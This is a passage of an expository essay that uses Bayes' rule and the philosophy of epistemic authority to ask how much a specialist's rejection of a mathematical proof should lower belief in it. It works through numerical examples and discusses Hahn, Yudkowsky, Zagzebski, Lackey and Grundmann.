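Mizrahi and his critics were arguing about how much more likely a claim becomes when an expert asserts it. Probability theory has a rule for calculating this, and since about 2004 several psychologists and philosophers have used it to rethink the informal fallacies. Their approach is called Bayesian, after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English clergyman who studied the rule. It treats an expert's verdict as evidence whose strength a listener can estimate, much like the result of a blood test.

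### Fallacies as weak arguments

Textbook lists of fallacies are problematic because many entries have respectable exceptions. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, discuss the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a poor argument, but "This drug is not toxic, because the tests found no toxic effects" has a similar form and can be a good one. Proper tests would probably have revealed toxic effects if the drug were toxic, but nobody has a test likely to detect ghosts or rule them out. Most people also think ghosts improbable to begin with. Hahn and Oaksford therefore attribute the ghost argument's weakness to its content, not its form. They treat strength as a matter of degree, with the textbook fallacies near the bottom of the scale.

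People who claim to have proved a theorem often defend the proof by saying that nobody has found a mistake. That is good evidence that the proof is correct if ten specialists have worked through it line by line, but it is no evidence if nobody has read it.

Hahn and Oaksford also distinguish how convinced someone ends up from how much the argument changed their mind, which they call its force. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid but has no force, because it gives nobody a new reason to believe the conclusion. An appeal to an expert is deductively invalid but can have a good deal of force. Two listeners may agree about an argument's force and still disagree about its conclusion. A specialist's objection may leave one of them nearly sure that a proof fails and the other merely doubtful, because they started with different opinions of the proof's author.

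### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If a proof has a 30% chance of being correct, the odds that it is flawed are 70 to 30, or 7 to 3. For any hypothesis H and evidence E,

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In symbols it is P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H), where P(E | H) means the probability of the evidence E given the hypothesis H. Evidence supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and does neither if the ratio is 1.

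The rule above follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E), and P(not-H | E) equals P(not-H) × P(E | not-H) ÷ P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and gives the rule.

A person's overall rate of success, which many of the studies Mizrahi cites report, is a poor measure of how strong their opinion is as evidence. Suppose nine in ten claimed proofs are flawed. A novice who rejects every proof unread is right 90% of the time, but his rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of a flaw, because he rejects the correct proofs too. A specialist who rejects 80% of the flawed proofs she reads and 5% of the correct ones is right only 81.5% of the time, yet her rejection is 16 times more probable if a proof is flawed than if it is correct.

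### One specialist rejects a proof

Suppose this specialist reads a claimed proof that has a 30% chance of being correct, and rejects it. The odds that it is flawed rise from 7:3 to 112:3 (7 × 16 = 112), so the chance that it is correct falls to 3 in 115, or 2.6%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 claimed proofs like this one, 300 are correct and 700 are flawed. The specialist rejects 15 of the correct ones and 560 of the flawed ones, so 15 of her 575 rejections, or 2.6%, are mistaken.

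Her acceptance would have been weaker evidence than her rejection, because she misses gaps more often than she imagines them. She accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones, so her acceptance is 4.75 times as probable if the proof is correct, and it would raise the chance of correctness from 30% to 67%.

This also reveals a difficulty with Lumer's proposal to set a claim's probability equal to the share of experts' claims that are true. For this specialist's rejections the share is 97.4%, but only because most of the proofs she reads are flawed. If she worked for a journal where nine in ten submitted proofs were correct, only 64% of her rejections would be right, even if she read just as carefully. A bystander who applies her success rate from one setting to another will therefore get the wrong probability. Lumer's condition that the listener has no better information should exclude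 such cases, but it is easy to overlook.

### From the proof to the theorem

So far the hypothesis has been that the proof is flawed, but a bystander often cares more about whether the theorem is true. Suppose the theorem would still have an 85% chance of being true if this proof failed, perhaps because mathematicians have checked many special cases or because it fits well with results they have proved.

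Before the experts give a verdict, the proof has a 30% chance of being correct, in which case the theorem is certainly true. If the proof is flawed (70%), the theorem still has an 85% chance of being true. The theorem's probability is therefore 30% plus 85% of 70%, or 89.5%. After the experts reject the proof, the chance that it is correct falls to 2.6%, and the theorem's probability falls to 2.6% plus 85% of 97.4%, or 85.4%.

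So after one expert rejects it, a proof that had a reasonable chance of being correct is almost certainly flawed, but belief in the theorem falls by only about four percentage points. Of the 575 rejected proofs in the example, 491 are attempts to prove a true theorem. An expert is 16 times more likely to reject a flawed proof than a correct one, but only about 1.5 times more likely to reject an attempted proof of a false theorem than of a true one.

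The rejection counts against the theorem because a false theorem can have only flawed proofs, while a true one can have valid or flawed proofs. The fall in belief in the theorem equals the fall in belief in the proof multiplied by the chance that the theorem is false if the proof fails. Here that is 27.4 points × 15%, or 4.1 points. Further rejections can't take belief in the theorem below 85%, because someone certain that the proof fails would still give the theorem that chance.

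None of this applies if the specialist has a counterexample to the theorem.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

A listener rarely knows a specialist's error rates, but often has some idea of whether the specialist is competent and honest. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) built a model that turns these impressions into a likelihood ratio. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences, with a table of probabilities attached.

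They started from Walton's critical questions. According to Madsen, in *Modelling Political Source Credibility of Election Candidates in the USA*, they argued that the six questions reduce to expertise, trustworthiness and consistency with other experts, and that consistency can be left out when nobody else has spoken. The network then has variables for whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is an expert, whether the speaker is trustworthy, and what the speaker reports. The first three influence the report but not one another. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, describe the usual reading, in which experts hold accurate beliefs and non-experts hold random ones, while trustworthy speakers report what they believe and untrustworthy ones report the opposite.

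Suppose a listener is 80% sure that a specialist is an expert on the methods a proof uses and 90% sure that she is trustworthy. In the simplest version of the model, experts are never mistaken and non-experts are right half the time. There is then a 72% chance that she is an honest expert, whose verdict is right, an 8% chance that she is a dishonest expert, whose verdict is wrong, and a 20% chance that her verdict is random. She will reject a flawed proof with probability 82% (72% plus half of 20%) and a correct one with probability 18% (8% plus half of 20%). The likelihood ratio is about 4.6, so her rejection lowers a 30% chance that the proof is correct to 8.6%. If the listener had no doubts about her, the ratio would be infinite and the chance would fall to zero, so even fairly mild doubts greatly weaken her verdict as evidence.

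In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) conclude from this kind of calculation that a source who is only partly reliable can change a listener's beliefs only so far, however strong the evidence she reports. Even if a specialist calls her objection "absolutely decisive", the listener's opinion of her reliability limits how convincing she can be.

### Do people reason this way?

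Hahn and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people combine source and content as the rule requires. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for example, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe. Dave had read about either one experiment or fifty that found no side effects, and his source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Jimmy should be. Better evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. The Bayesian account predicts this, because doubt about the source reduces the value of strong evidence.

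Harris and colleagues tested their own network in two experiments with a similar method. Participants read dialogues in which one character hears of an expert's opinion, then rated from 0 to 100 how convinced that character should be. The dialogues described the experts in plain terms, as trustworthy or not. The ratings broadly agreed with the model. Young and de‐Wit report that the model accounted for 85–90% of the variation in average ratings between versions of the dialogue, a range that also covers a related study by the psychologist Jens Koed Madsen. Responses were noisier when another character disagreed with the expert.

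Such a close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging hides how much individuals differ and because Harris and colleagues estimated some of the model's quantities from the same ratings it was meant to explain. Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, avoided the second problem by asking people for every quantity in advance. In the summer of 2015 he asked 252 Americans how expert and trustworthy they thought five presidential candidates were, and how likely speakers of various kinds were to support a policy that was in fact good or bad. He then told them that a candidate had supported or attacked an unnamed policy. The model's predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in average opinions of the policy, but for only 46% of the variation among individuals when the candidate supported the policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it.

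On average, Madsen's respondents thought that a trustworthy expert would support a good policy 80% of the time and a bad one 23% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. They thought that an untrustworthy speaker with no expertise would support a good policy 18% of the time and a bad one 71% of the time, so an endorsement from such a speaker counts heavily against the policy. This does not fit the usual reading of the model, in which an endorsement from someone who knows nothing and lies about it should be no evidence either way, because reversing a random belief gives another random belief. People seem to lump incompetence and dishonesty together as general badness.

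In a follow-up with 511 people, Madsen named two candidates one after the other. Under Bayes' rule the order should not matter, because the product of the likelihood ratios is the same either way. But it did matter in most of the comparisons, and the candidate named second tended to have more influence.

These experiments give some evidence that listeners weigh expert verdicts roughly as the rule recommends, but no evidence that the experts are right.

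### Prejudice and surprise

Whately suspected eminent people of jealousy toward anyone who brought them something new. Young and de‐Wit's version of the network adds a variable for bias, which makes it possible to calculate how much such a motive weakens an opinion as evidence. A fully biased source supports or opposes a claim according to which side it favours, whether or not the claim is true. They designed the model for politics and tested it on 145 British participants, who read dialogues about a fictional government's policies. The model's average prediction was within 10 points out of 100 of the participants' average answer in every condition.

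Suppose the specialist from the earlier example rejects an outsider's proof without reading it half the time and reads it properly the other half. She will then reject 52.5% of correct proofs and 90% of flawed ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 1.7, and her rejection lowers the chance that the proof is correct from 30% only to 20%. If she accepts the proof, however, she must have read it, so her acceptance is exactly as strong evidence as an impartial colleague's. Young and de‐Wit's model similarly implies that sources are more persuasive when they argue against their own side.

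A verdict can also change a listener's opinion of the person who gives it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports that people trusted speakers less after they made implausible claims, such as a clinical nurse specialist recommending valium for a severe cough. This is reasonable under the Bayesian models the paper discusses, but it can lead to bad conclusions. An author might be 99.9% sure of his proof and 80% sure that a specialist is reliable, where a reliable specialist is always right and an unreliable one gives random verdicts. If she rejects the proof, his confidence in it falls only to 99.1%, while his confidence that she is reliable falls to less than 1%. He has followed Bayes' rule correctly, but his initial confidence in the proof was too high.

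### Counting heads

If a second specialist with the same error rates reads the proof independently and also rejects it, the odds that it is flawed rise by another factor of 16, to 1,792 to 3. The chance that the proof is correct falls from 2.6% to 0.17%.

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting the majority of a large group. His jury theorem concerns a group that must choose between two answers, one of them right. If the members judge independently and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. When each expert is right only 55% of the time, like the watch in Mizrahi's comparison, the majority in a group of three is right 57% of the time. This rises to 84% for a group of 101 and about 99.9% for a group of 1,001. If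 each member is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

The independence condition requires that, once we know whether the proof is correct, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Good judges tend to agree because they are all responding to the same proof, and this agreement doesn't violate the condition.

Specialists often fail this condition, most obviously by repeating one another. Suppose that the second specialist passes on what the first one said half the time and reads the proof herself the other half. After the first rejection, she will reject a correct proof with probability 52.5% and a flawed one with probability 90%. Her rejection raises the odds that the proof is flawed only from 112:3 to 192:3, leaving a 1.5% chance that it is correct, compared with 0.17% if she always read the proof herself. It would take more than five rejections from specialists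 like her to match one from a specialist who always does.

| What the listener hears | Chance the proof is correct | Chance the theorem is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 89.5% |
| One rejection | 2.6% | 85.4% |
| Two rejections, the second repeated half the time | 1.5% | 85.2% |
| Two independent rejections | 0.17% | 85.0% |
| One rejection and one independent acceptance | 11% | 86.7% |
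| One acceptance | 67% | 95.1% |

Experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same source. For example, the standard reference work might misstate a lemma, so that anyone who relies on it will think a correct step is wrong. Suppose errors like this would lead every specialist in the field to reject the same 2% of correct proofs. Then even if all of them reject a proof, and would be certain to reject a flawed one, the chance that the proof is correct cannot fall below about 0.85%. That is five times the chance that would remain after rejections by just two independent readers. Past a certain point, one reader from a different tradition is more useful than ten more from the same one.

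Headcounts also give every vote the same weight. With the error rates in the table, a rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance, so one of each does not cancel out. In Walton's example, Bob and Bill's contradictory verdicts cancel only if the two are equally reliable and each is as likely to accept a correct proof as to reject a flawed one.

Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017), in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, examine how many laypeople it takes to counter an expert. For a claimed proof, the answer depends on whether laypeople can tell a correct proof from a flawed one at all. If each layperson were even 1.1 times as likely to approve a correct proof as a flawed one, about 29 independent approvals would offset the specialist's rejection. If laypeople were equally likely to approve either, no number would be enough. Most people who have an opinion about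 a famous proof probably got it from the same few news stories, so it is doubtful that one could find 29 independent approvals.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

The figures in the example (30%, 5%, 80% and 85%) are assumptions. Walton and the critical-thinking theorist Robert Ennis have both complained that putting numbers on premises requires more precision than people usually have.

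Hahn and Oaksford reply that probabilities between 0 and 1 exist to express uncertainty, and that nobody has to state them precisely. A person may give a range, or use a five-point scale from "very unlikely" (0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9). They compare this to measuring length, where it often makes no difference whether something is 5 or 6 centimetres long. To find out whether the imprecision matters, they recommend sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumed figures and seeing how much the answer changes.

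The estimate for the rejected proof changes quite a lot with the assumptions. If the initial chance of correctness is between 10% and 50%, and the specialist wrongly rejects between 5% and 20% of correct proofs, then the chance of correctness after one rejection is between 0.7% and 20%. That range is too wide to treat the 2.6% as a finding.

People with no idea how likely a proof is to be correct can reasonably start from different probabilities. Giving "correct" and "flawed" equal chances makes it 50%, but dividing the possibilities equally into "correct", "has a gap that the author can repair" and "hopeless" makes it 33%. Hahn and Oaksford discuss a similar case, about drawing coloured balls from an urn, and answer that the starting point need not matter once there is enough evidence. Here it matters little after a single rejection, which lowers the 50% to 5.9% and the 33% to 3%.

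Walton also avoids probabilities because he favours a rule, named after the Greek philosopher Theophrastus, that the conclusion of a chain of deductive steps is at least as strong as the weakest step. Probabilities do not always follow this rule, which seems to be an advantage when judging proofs. If a reader is 99% sure of each of a proof's 100 steps, and the doubts are unrelated, the rule would let her be 99% sure of the whole proof, but the chance that every step is right is about 37%.

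The result about the theorem is more robust than the 2.6% figure because it depends mainly on the structure of the problem. Over the same ranges of assumptions, belief in the theorem falls by one to seven percentage points, provided that the theorem would still have an 85% chance of being true if the proof failed. If mathematicians had no idea whether the theorem was true, and so gave it a 50% chance without the proof, one rejection would lower the theorem's probability from 65% to about 51%. That is a large fall, but it leaves the listener roughly where they would be without the proof.

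The objection is strongest against the 5% figure. If the specialist catches 90% of flawed proofs instead of 80%, the chance that a proof she rejects is correct falls only from 2.6% to 2.3%. If she wrongly rejects 10% of correct proofs instead of 5%, that chance nearly doubles, to 5.1%. So how strong a rejection is as evidence depends above all on how often specialists reject correct proofs.

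## Whether the experts' verdict still counts for someone who has followed the proof

So far the listener has known the proof only from what other people said of it. But a reader may have worked through the proof himself and thought every step was right before a specialist announces that it fails. Three responses have able defenders. He could ignore her verdict, since he has seen the argument for himself, adopt her opinion in place of his own, or weigh the two against each other.

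### Argument screens off authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) gives a simple case for ignoring the verdict. Arthur hears two surprising statements about rocks. He thinks the one from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and gives 10% to the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics, this time with reasons. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's depends on several leaps of faith. Both men insist that they have given the best explanation they can. Arthur gives David's statement 90% and Ernie's 10%.

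Arthur might believe Barry over Charles because Barry has more authority, and David over Ernie because David has the better argument. Authority and argument seem to work the same way here, but they differ once Arthur learns more. Say he finds that Barry and Charles have equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. If Arthur can understand the arguments, Barry now has at most a slight advantage over Charles, but David keeps a great advantage over Ernie. Someone who has followed the whole argument therefore has little left to learn from the speaker's authority, though someone who knows only the speaker's authority still wants to hear the argument.

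Yudkowsky explains this with an idea from probability theory. One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, learning the second gives us no more information about the question. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night and the pavement is slippery for 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. If they learn that the sprinkler is running, they should raise this to 90%. Knowing that it is night then makes no difference to the estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

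Truth, argument and expert belief form a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe the claims. Someone who knows only what the experts believe can infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. Someone who already has the arguments can skip the experts:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

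That is, the probability that the claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief, equals its probability given the argument alone.

Proofs seem to be the ideal case for this formula, because the specialist and the reader can examine the same pages. If the formula applies, the specialist's verdict should matter no more to the reader than learning that it is night matters to someone who can see whether the sprinkler is on.

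### What the reader actually knows

Yudkowsky himself qualifies the formula. Good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and a listener cannot make up for what a lesser authority missed by studying the evidence that person did consider. Few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and judging a step in the rest may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience with the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But a stronger argument easily outweighs this difference. Because "algebra trumps authority", as he puts it, Yudkowsky was able to find a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books.

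For a proof, both concessions amount to the chance that the reader has missed an error. Evidence on the other side, such as a counterexample, would mean that the proof has a gap the reader didn't see, and trained judgement matters because it helps people see gaps.

This chance also limits the formula. In the formula, Arthur knows the argument itself, including how good it is. The reader has only his impression of the argument, which depends on his training, his patience and how tired he was. The specialist judges the same argument separately, so the specialist's verdict is still useful to the reader, just as a second thermometer is useful after reading the first. Yudkowsky does require that Arthur understand all the technical arguments, but a reader can feel that he understands a proof when he doesn't.

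One commenter on the essay imagines a mathematically inclined high school student who checks every step of a proof and finds nothing wrong. A mathematician then glances at the proof and says it is invalid. The commenter thinks the student should at least hesitate. Another commenter, writing seventeen years after the essay, says that popular cranks succeed with audiences who wrongly believe they can follow all the technical arguments, and that a partial check may well miss the single flaw that ruins a proof.

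An early commenter objected that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually rely too much on authority when they can partly judge the argument themselves, since experts also follow one another and overlook mathematical errors. He made an exception for global warming because he thought there were so many observations that someone who tried to check them all would do even worse than someone who tried to choose an authority.

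The objection has less force against the author of a proof, who is supposed to put everything necessary on the page, than against the specialist. She may write that an estimate on page 12 looks wrong, though she rejected the proof because the same method, if it worked, would also prove something false. A reader who shows that the estimate is fine has answered only the reason she wrote down. He should ask whether she has others before he decides that she has no case.

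### Letting the expert's belief replace one's own reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person has good reasons to believe a claim if he has good reasons to believe that other people have good reasons to believe it. Because a layman is the expert's inferior on the expert's subject, he writes, "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Jonathan Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, describes the same situation as a tension between two things people value, thinking for themselves and finding the truth, since the best available way to find the truth is typically to rely on someone else.

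Hardwig also held that a reason of this kind is not evidence that the claim is true. That is hard to accept if the experts are any good, because they are then more likely to believe a claim if it is true than if it is false, and evidence requires only that. His case for relying on experts does not depend on his view that such reasons are not evidence.

Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, turns such reliance into a rule called preemption. On her view, someone who takes another person as an authority lets that person's belief replace their own reasons on the question instead of adding it to them. She adapted the rule from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain political authority. She thinks a person should believe on authority if he judges, as conscientiously as he can, that he is more likely to get the truth by believing what the authority believes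 than by trying to work it out himself.

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, reports Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the law requires it. His hurry and his fear of a fine are still reasons for him, but they play no part in his decision. In the same way, a reader who takes the specialist as his authority should believe that the proof fails because she believes it does, and should give no weight to having found nothing wrong himself.

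The main support for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. Raz imagines someone who makes more mistakes than the authority on a certain kind of question. This person makes up his own mind, then gives extra weight to the authority's answer if the two disagree. In the cases where he ends up siding with the authority, his error rate falls to the authority's, but where he keeps his own opinion, it stays as high as it was. He can therefore match the authority's record only by always following the authority.

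Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, and if their choices are unrelated to the flashes, they are right only 62.5% of the time.

Arnon Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but not this defence of it. Raz's example was financial shares, which one can only sell or keep. With a claim, one can also suspend judgement, and a person who disagrees with an expert may sometimes do better to do that, because he at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replied that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that a person will have the best record if he does so whenever the expert does.

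### Objections from Lackey and Jäger

Lackey doubts that the track-record argument supports preemption, even if a person should always side with the authority. The authority's word might be so strong a reason that it always outweighs the others, which would produce the same record. She also denies that always siding with the authority gives the best record. "Follow the authority except when you know that she is wrong" would do better, and applying that policy requires using one's own reasons.

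A calculation supports this view. Take the specialist from the earlier example, who rejects 80% of flawed proofs and 5% of correct ones, and suppose that the reader finds no error in 95% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claimed proofs, 300 of them correct, the specialist judges 845 correctly and the reader 705. The reader would also get 845 right by always adopting the specialist's verdict, but about 915 by calling a proof correct only when neither of them has found an error.

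Raz assumed that someone who overrides an authority is still wrong more often than the authority in those cases. This reader overrides the specialist only when he has found an error in a proof she accepted, and then he is right about 85% of the time. He never overrides her when she rejects a proof. So when she rejects one, he should conclude on either view, preemption or weighing, that it is probably flawed. The two views differ only about how sure he should be.

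Lackey's other objections concern authorities who go badly wrong. Suppose a man regards his pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the man knows about women, he has nothing left to make the claim look outrageous. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can make us stop regarding someone as an authority, as when a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that this amounts to weighing what the authority says against what one already knows.

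She also asks what someone should do when two authorities disagree, since each verdict is supposed to replace all his other reasons. A person who relies completely on an authority and later loses faith in her may find that he has collected no evidence of his own. A student who stopped thinking about a proof the day his supervisor rejected it would have this problem if the supervisor later turned out to be careless.

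In *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Christoph Jäger asks why a learner should assume that the expert has already considered the learner's reasons. He retells a story by the logician Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight that would pass point A at 9,500 feet and continue to point B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by way of C and D, gave no reason, and took off. Bocheński followed. The story leaves unclear whether the instructor knew Bocheński's reasons, or whether they were bad ones.

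Preemption also has odd results when the learner and the expert agree. A student who understands Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers would have to base her belief in the theorem on her professor's belief instead of on the proof. Jäger counts this as a step backwards. He points out that good teachers want pupils to see where they went wrong and why, not to exchange their own reasons for the teacher's opinion. He calls someone who helps others see this, perhaps without knowing the answer, a Socratic authority.

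This point about teaching is a strong objection to preemption as an account of what experts are for, but it does not show how likely the proof is to be correct.

### Grundmann's defence

Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a more limited version of preemption. In this version, an expert's judgement replaces only the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's field. It does so only if there is no reason to think that the layperson has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on reasons from outside her field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. When these conditions hold, the expert has already considered the layperson's evidence and is better at assessing it. If the layperson counts it again, his conclusion will move away from hers and so will probably be less rational.

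A reader of a proof meets these conditions unusually well, because he and the specialist have read the same pages and the proof is either correct or not. If preemption works in any case, it should work in his.

Grundmann gives a similar example, in which a student in an introductory logic course thinks an argument is clearly invalid. His instructor tells him that it is valid but is in too much of a hurry to explain why. Grundmann thinks the student should believe her, however wrong it seems to him. Strong impressions often mislead people, as in the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to show that the car is not there. About 85% of people decline to switch to the remaining door, though switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

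Grundmann does not think mathematical reasoning is exempt either. Suppose neuroscientists discover that a pattern of brain activity is associated with mistaken proofs, and they tell you that your brain showed this pattern while you were writing yours. You would lose your justification for trusting the proof, even if you could find nothing wrong with it.

He compares the layperson's impression to the red look of an object under a red lamp, which is no evidence of the object's color once we know about the lamp. But that is because white objects look as red as red ones under such a lamp. The reader's check is different, because the reader finds errors much more often in flawed proofs than in correct ones. Finding none is therefore still some evidence that the proof is correct, even if the specialist is a far better judge.

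Grundmann's view of large groups is also a reason to give the reader's check some weight. He accepts that if 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, do a calculation independently and all get the same answer, their agreement outweighs the opinion of an expert who is right 90% of the time. That is possible only if each layperson's answer adds a little weight. A reader who would count the checks of 1,000 other amateurs therefore has no good reason to leave out his own.

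Preemption therefore works best as an approximation. When the expert is much more reliable than the layperson, the layperson's own reasons make so little difference that he can usually ignore them.

### The verdict as evidence about the reader

The specialist's verdict is evidence about the reader's reasoning as well as about the proof. David Christensen (2021) observes that when someone whose thinking we have good reason to respect disagrees with us, this is generally evidence against the reliability of our own thinking on the matter. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. The neuroscientists' report in Grundmann's example is evidence of this kind, since it contains nothing about the theorem but should make the author less sure that he reasoned correctly.

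On the philosopher Thomas Kelly's "total evidence" view, what a person should believe depends on the evidence about the subject as well as on what other people make of it. If two people study the same evidence and one of them misjudges it, their beliefs are not equally justified, because the evidence still favours one side. A reader who has correctly followed a correct proof has about as good a reason to believe the theorem as anyone can have, and it would be strange if a specialist's mistaken objection could cancel that reason completely.

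Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that if I regard someone as my equal on a question, I should give her conclusion the same weight as my own. Otherwise I could come to think myself the better judge merely by counting each of our disagreements as her mistake. Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, rejects both Elga's view and Kelly's, and argues for preemption even in disputes between equals.

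Kelly seems right that a reader who has really followed the proof is better placed than one who has skipped over a gap. But both may feel equally sure, so advice that depends on which kind of reader someone is does not help him find out. A reader who has some idea of how often he misses errors can still take account of both the proof and the experts' verdict.

### A reader checks the proof

Suppose again that a claimed proof has a 30% chance of being correct. The reader, who finds no error in 95% of correct proofs and in 40% of flawed ones, checks this one and finds no error. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is correct rises to about 50%. Then the specialist rejects it, and the chance falls to 6%.

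Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such proofs, 300 are correct and 700 are flawed. The reader finds no error in 285 of the correct proofs and 280 of the flawed ones. Of these, the specialist rejects about 14 correct proofs and 224 flawed ones. So of the 238 proofs that the reader accepted and the specialist rejected, about 6% are correct.

A bystander who had read nothing would have put the chance at 2.6% after the same rejection. The reader's work has more than doubled that figure, but the proof is still very probably flawed. Everything depends on how good his check was:

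| Share of flawed proofs in which the reader finds no error | Chance the proof is correct after his check | After the specialist's rejection |
|---|---|---|
| He has not read the proof | 30% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 50% | 6% |
| 20%, the same as the specialist | 67% | 11% |
| 5% | 89% | 34% |
| 1% | 98% | 72% |

In every row where the reader has read the proof, he finds no error in 95% of correct proofs. After the rejection, he can still think the proof more likely correct than not only if he misses errors in fewer than about one in forty flawed proofs. This partly supports Kelly, since a careful enough reader may hold out against the specialist. But few people have tested themselves on proofs with known errors, and a reader who merely feels careful should not put himself in the bottom row.

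The calculation assumes that the reader and the specialist miss errors independently, but a subtle gap is hard for both of them to see. Suppose half of the flawed proofs have obvious gaps, which the reader misses 10% of the time and the specialist misses 5% of the time. The other half have subtle gaps, which the reader misses 70% of the time and the specialist misses 35% of the time. Their average rates are the same as before, but the final figure rises from 6% to about 7%. The specialist would have to miss subtle gaps much more often than this to make a large difference.

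### When the specialist names the step

The reader's position changes if the specialist explains her verdict. Suppose she writes, "The inequality in line 40 is false when n is 2." The reader puts 2 into the inequality and finds that she is right. He now knows that the proof fails as written, and he would know it just as well if an anonymous stranger had raised the objection.

Yudkowsky's formula fits a single line much better than it fits the whole proof, because the reader can know everything relevant about that line. Grundmann's version of preemption is consistent with this, since he counts someone as an expert relative to another person only where she is the more reliable of the two. He suggests that a calculator may be no authority on 2 + 2, even for people who need it for harder sums. On a single piece of arithmetic, the reader may likewise be as reliable as the specialist.

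How much the mathematician's reputation still matters depends on how reliably the reader can test her objections. Suppose that 90% of her objections are right but only half of the stranger's, and that the reader judges an objection correctly 95% of the time. An objection he judges right has a 99.4% chance of being right if it came from her and a 95% chance if it came from the stranger. An objection he judges wrong still has a 32% chance of being right if it came from her, compared with 5% if it came from the stranger. The student who cannot see the point of the mathematician's objection is therefore right to hesitate.

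When a test goes wrong only once in 1,000 cases, as with a simple calculation or a run through a proof checker, it hardly matters who made the objection. If the test confirms the objection, the chance that the objection is right is at least 99.9%, whoever made it. If the test contradicts it, that chance is below 1%, even if it came from the specialist.

If the specialist's objection turns out to be wrong, the reader's confidence in the proof should depend on how much of it she read. If she stopped at line 40, her rejection is no evidence about the later lines, and his confidence should return to about 50%. If she read to the end and found no other error, she has in effect accepted the proof, and with her error rates this would raise the chance that it is correct to about 83%.

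All of this requires a specialist who can say what is wrong. Lackey thinks that experts should be able to do so, and that we should treat them as advisors, weighing what they say as jurors weigh the testimony of experts from both sides of a trial. In one of her examples, the oncologist Matilda has a day off when a patient's scans arrive. Her colleague Nancy reviews them and has time to tell her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer, which Matilda then gives to the patient. She is right, and Lackey allows that she may even know it, but she should not assert it as an expert because she could not answer any questions about the evidence.

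A specialist who rejects a proof because a trusted colleague rejected it is in Matilda's position. The reader should ask her which step fails, and if she doesn't know, he should ask the colleague. If the answer depends on a theory he has never studied, he should keep his estimate at about 6% until he finds someone who can test it.

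## How often experts have been wrong about proofs and conjectures

The calculations so far assume that a specialist rejects 5% of the correct proofs she reads, but nobody has measured the real rate. The historical record helps a little, since it contains some famous mistakes about proofs and many more correct dismissals that hardly anyone remembers. Researchers have also run experiments on how mathematicians judge arguments, and in 2026 AI systems settled enough old conjectures that we can compare the answers with what specialists had expected.

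### A flawed proof that specialists accepted

In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border never share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

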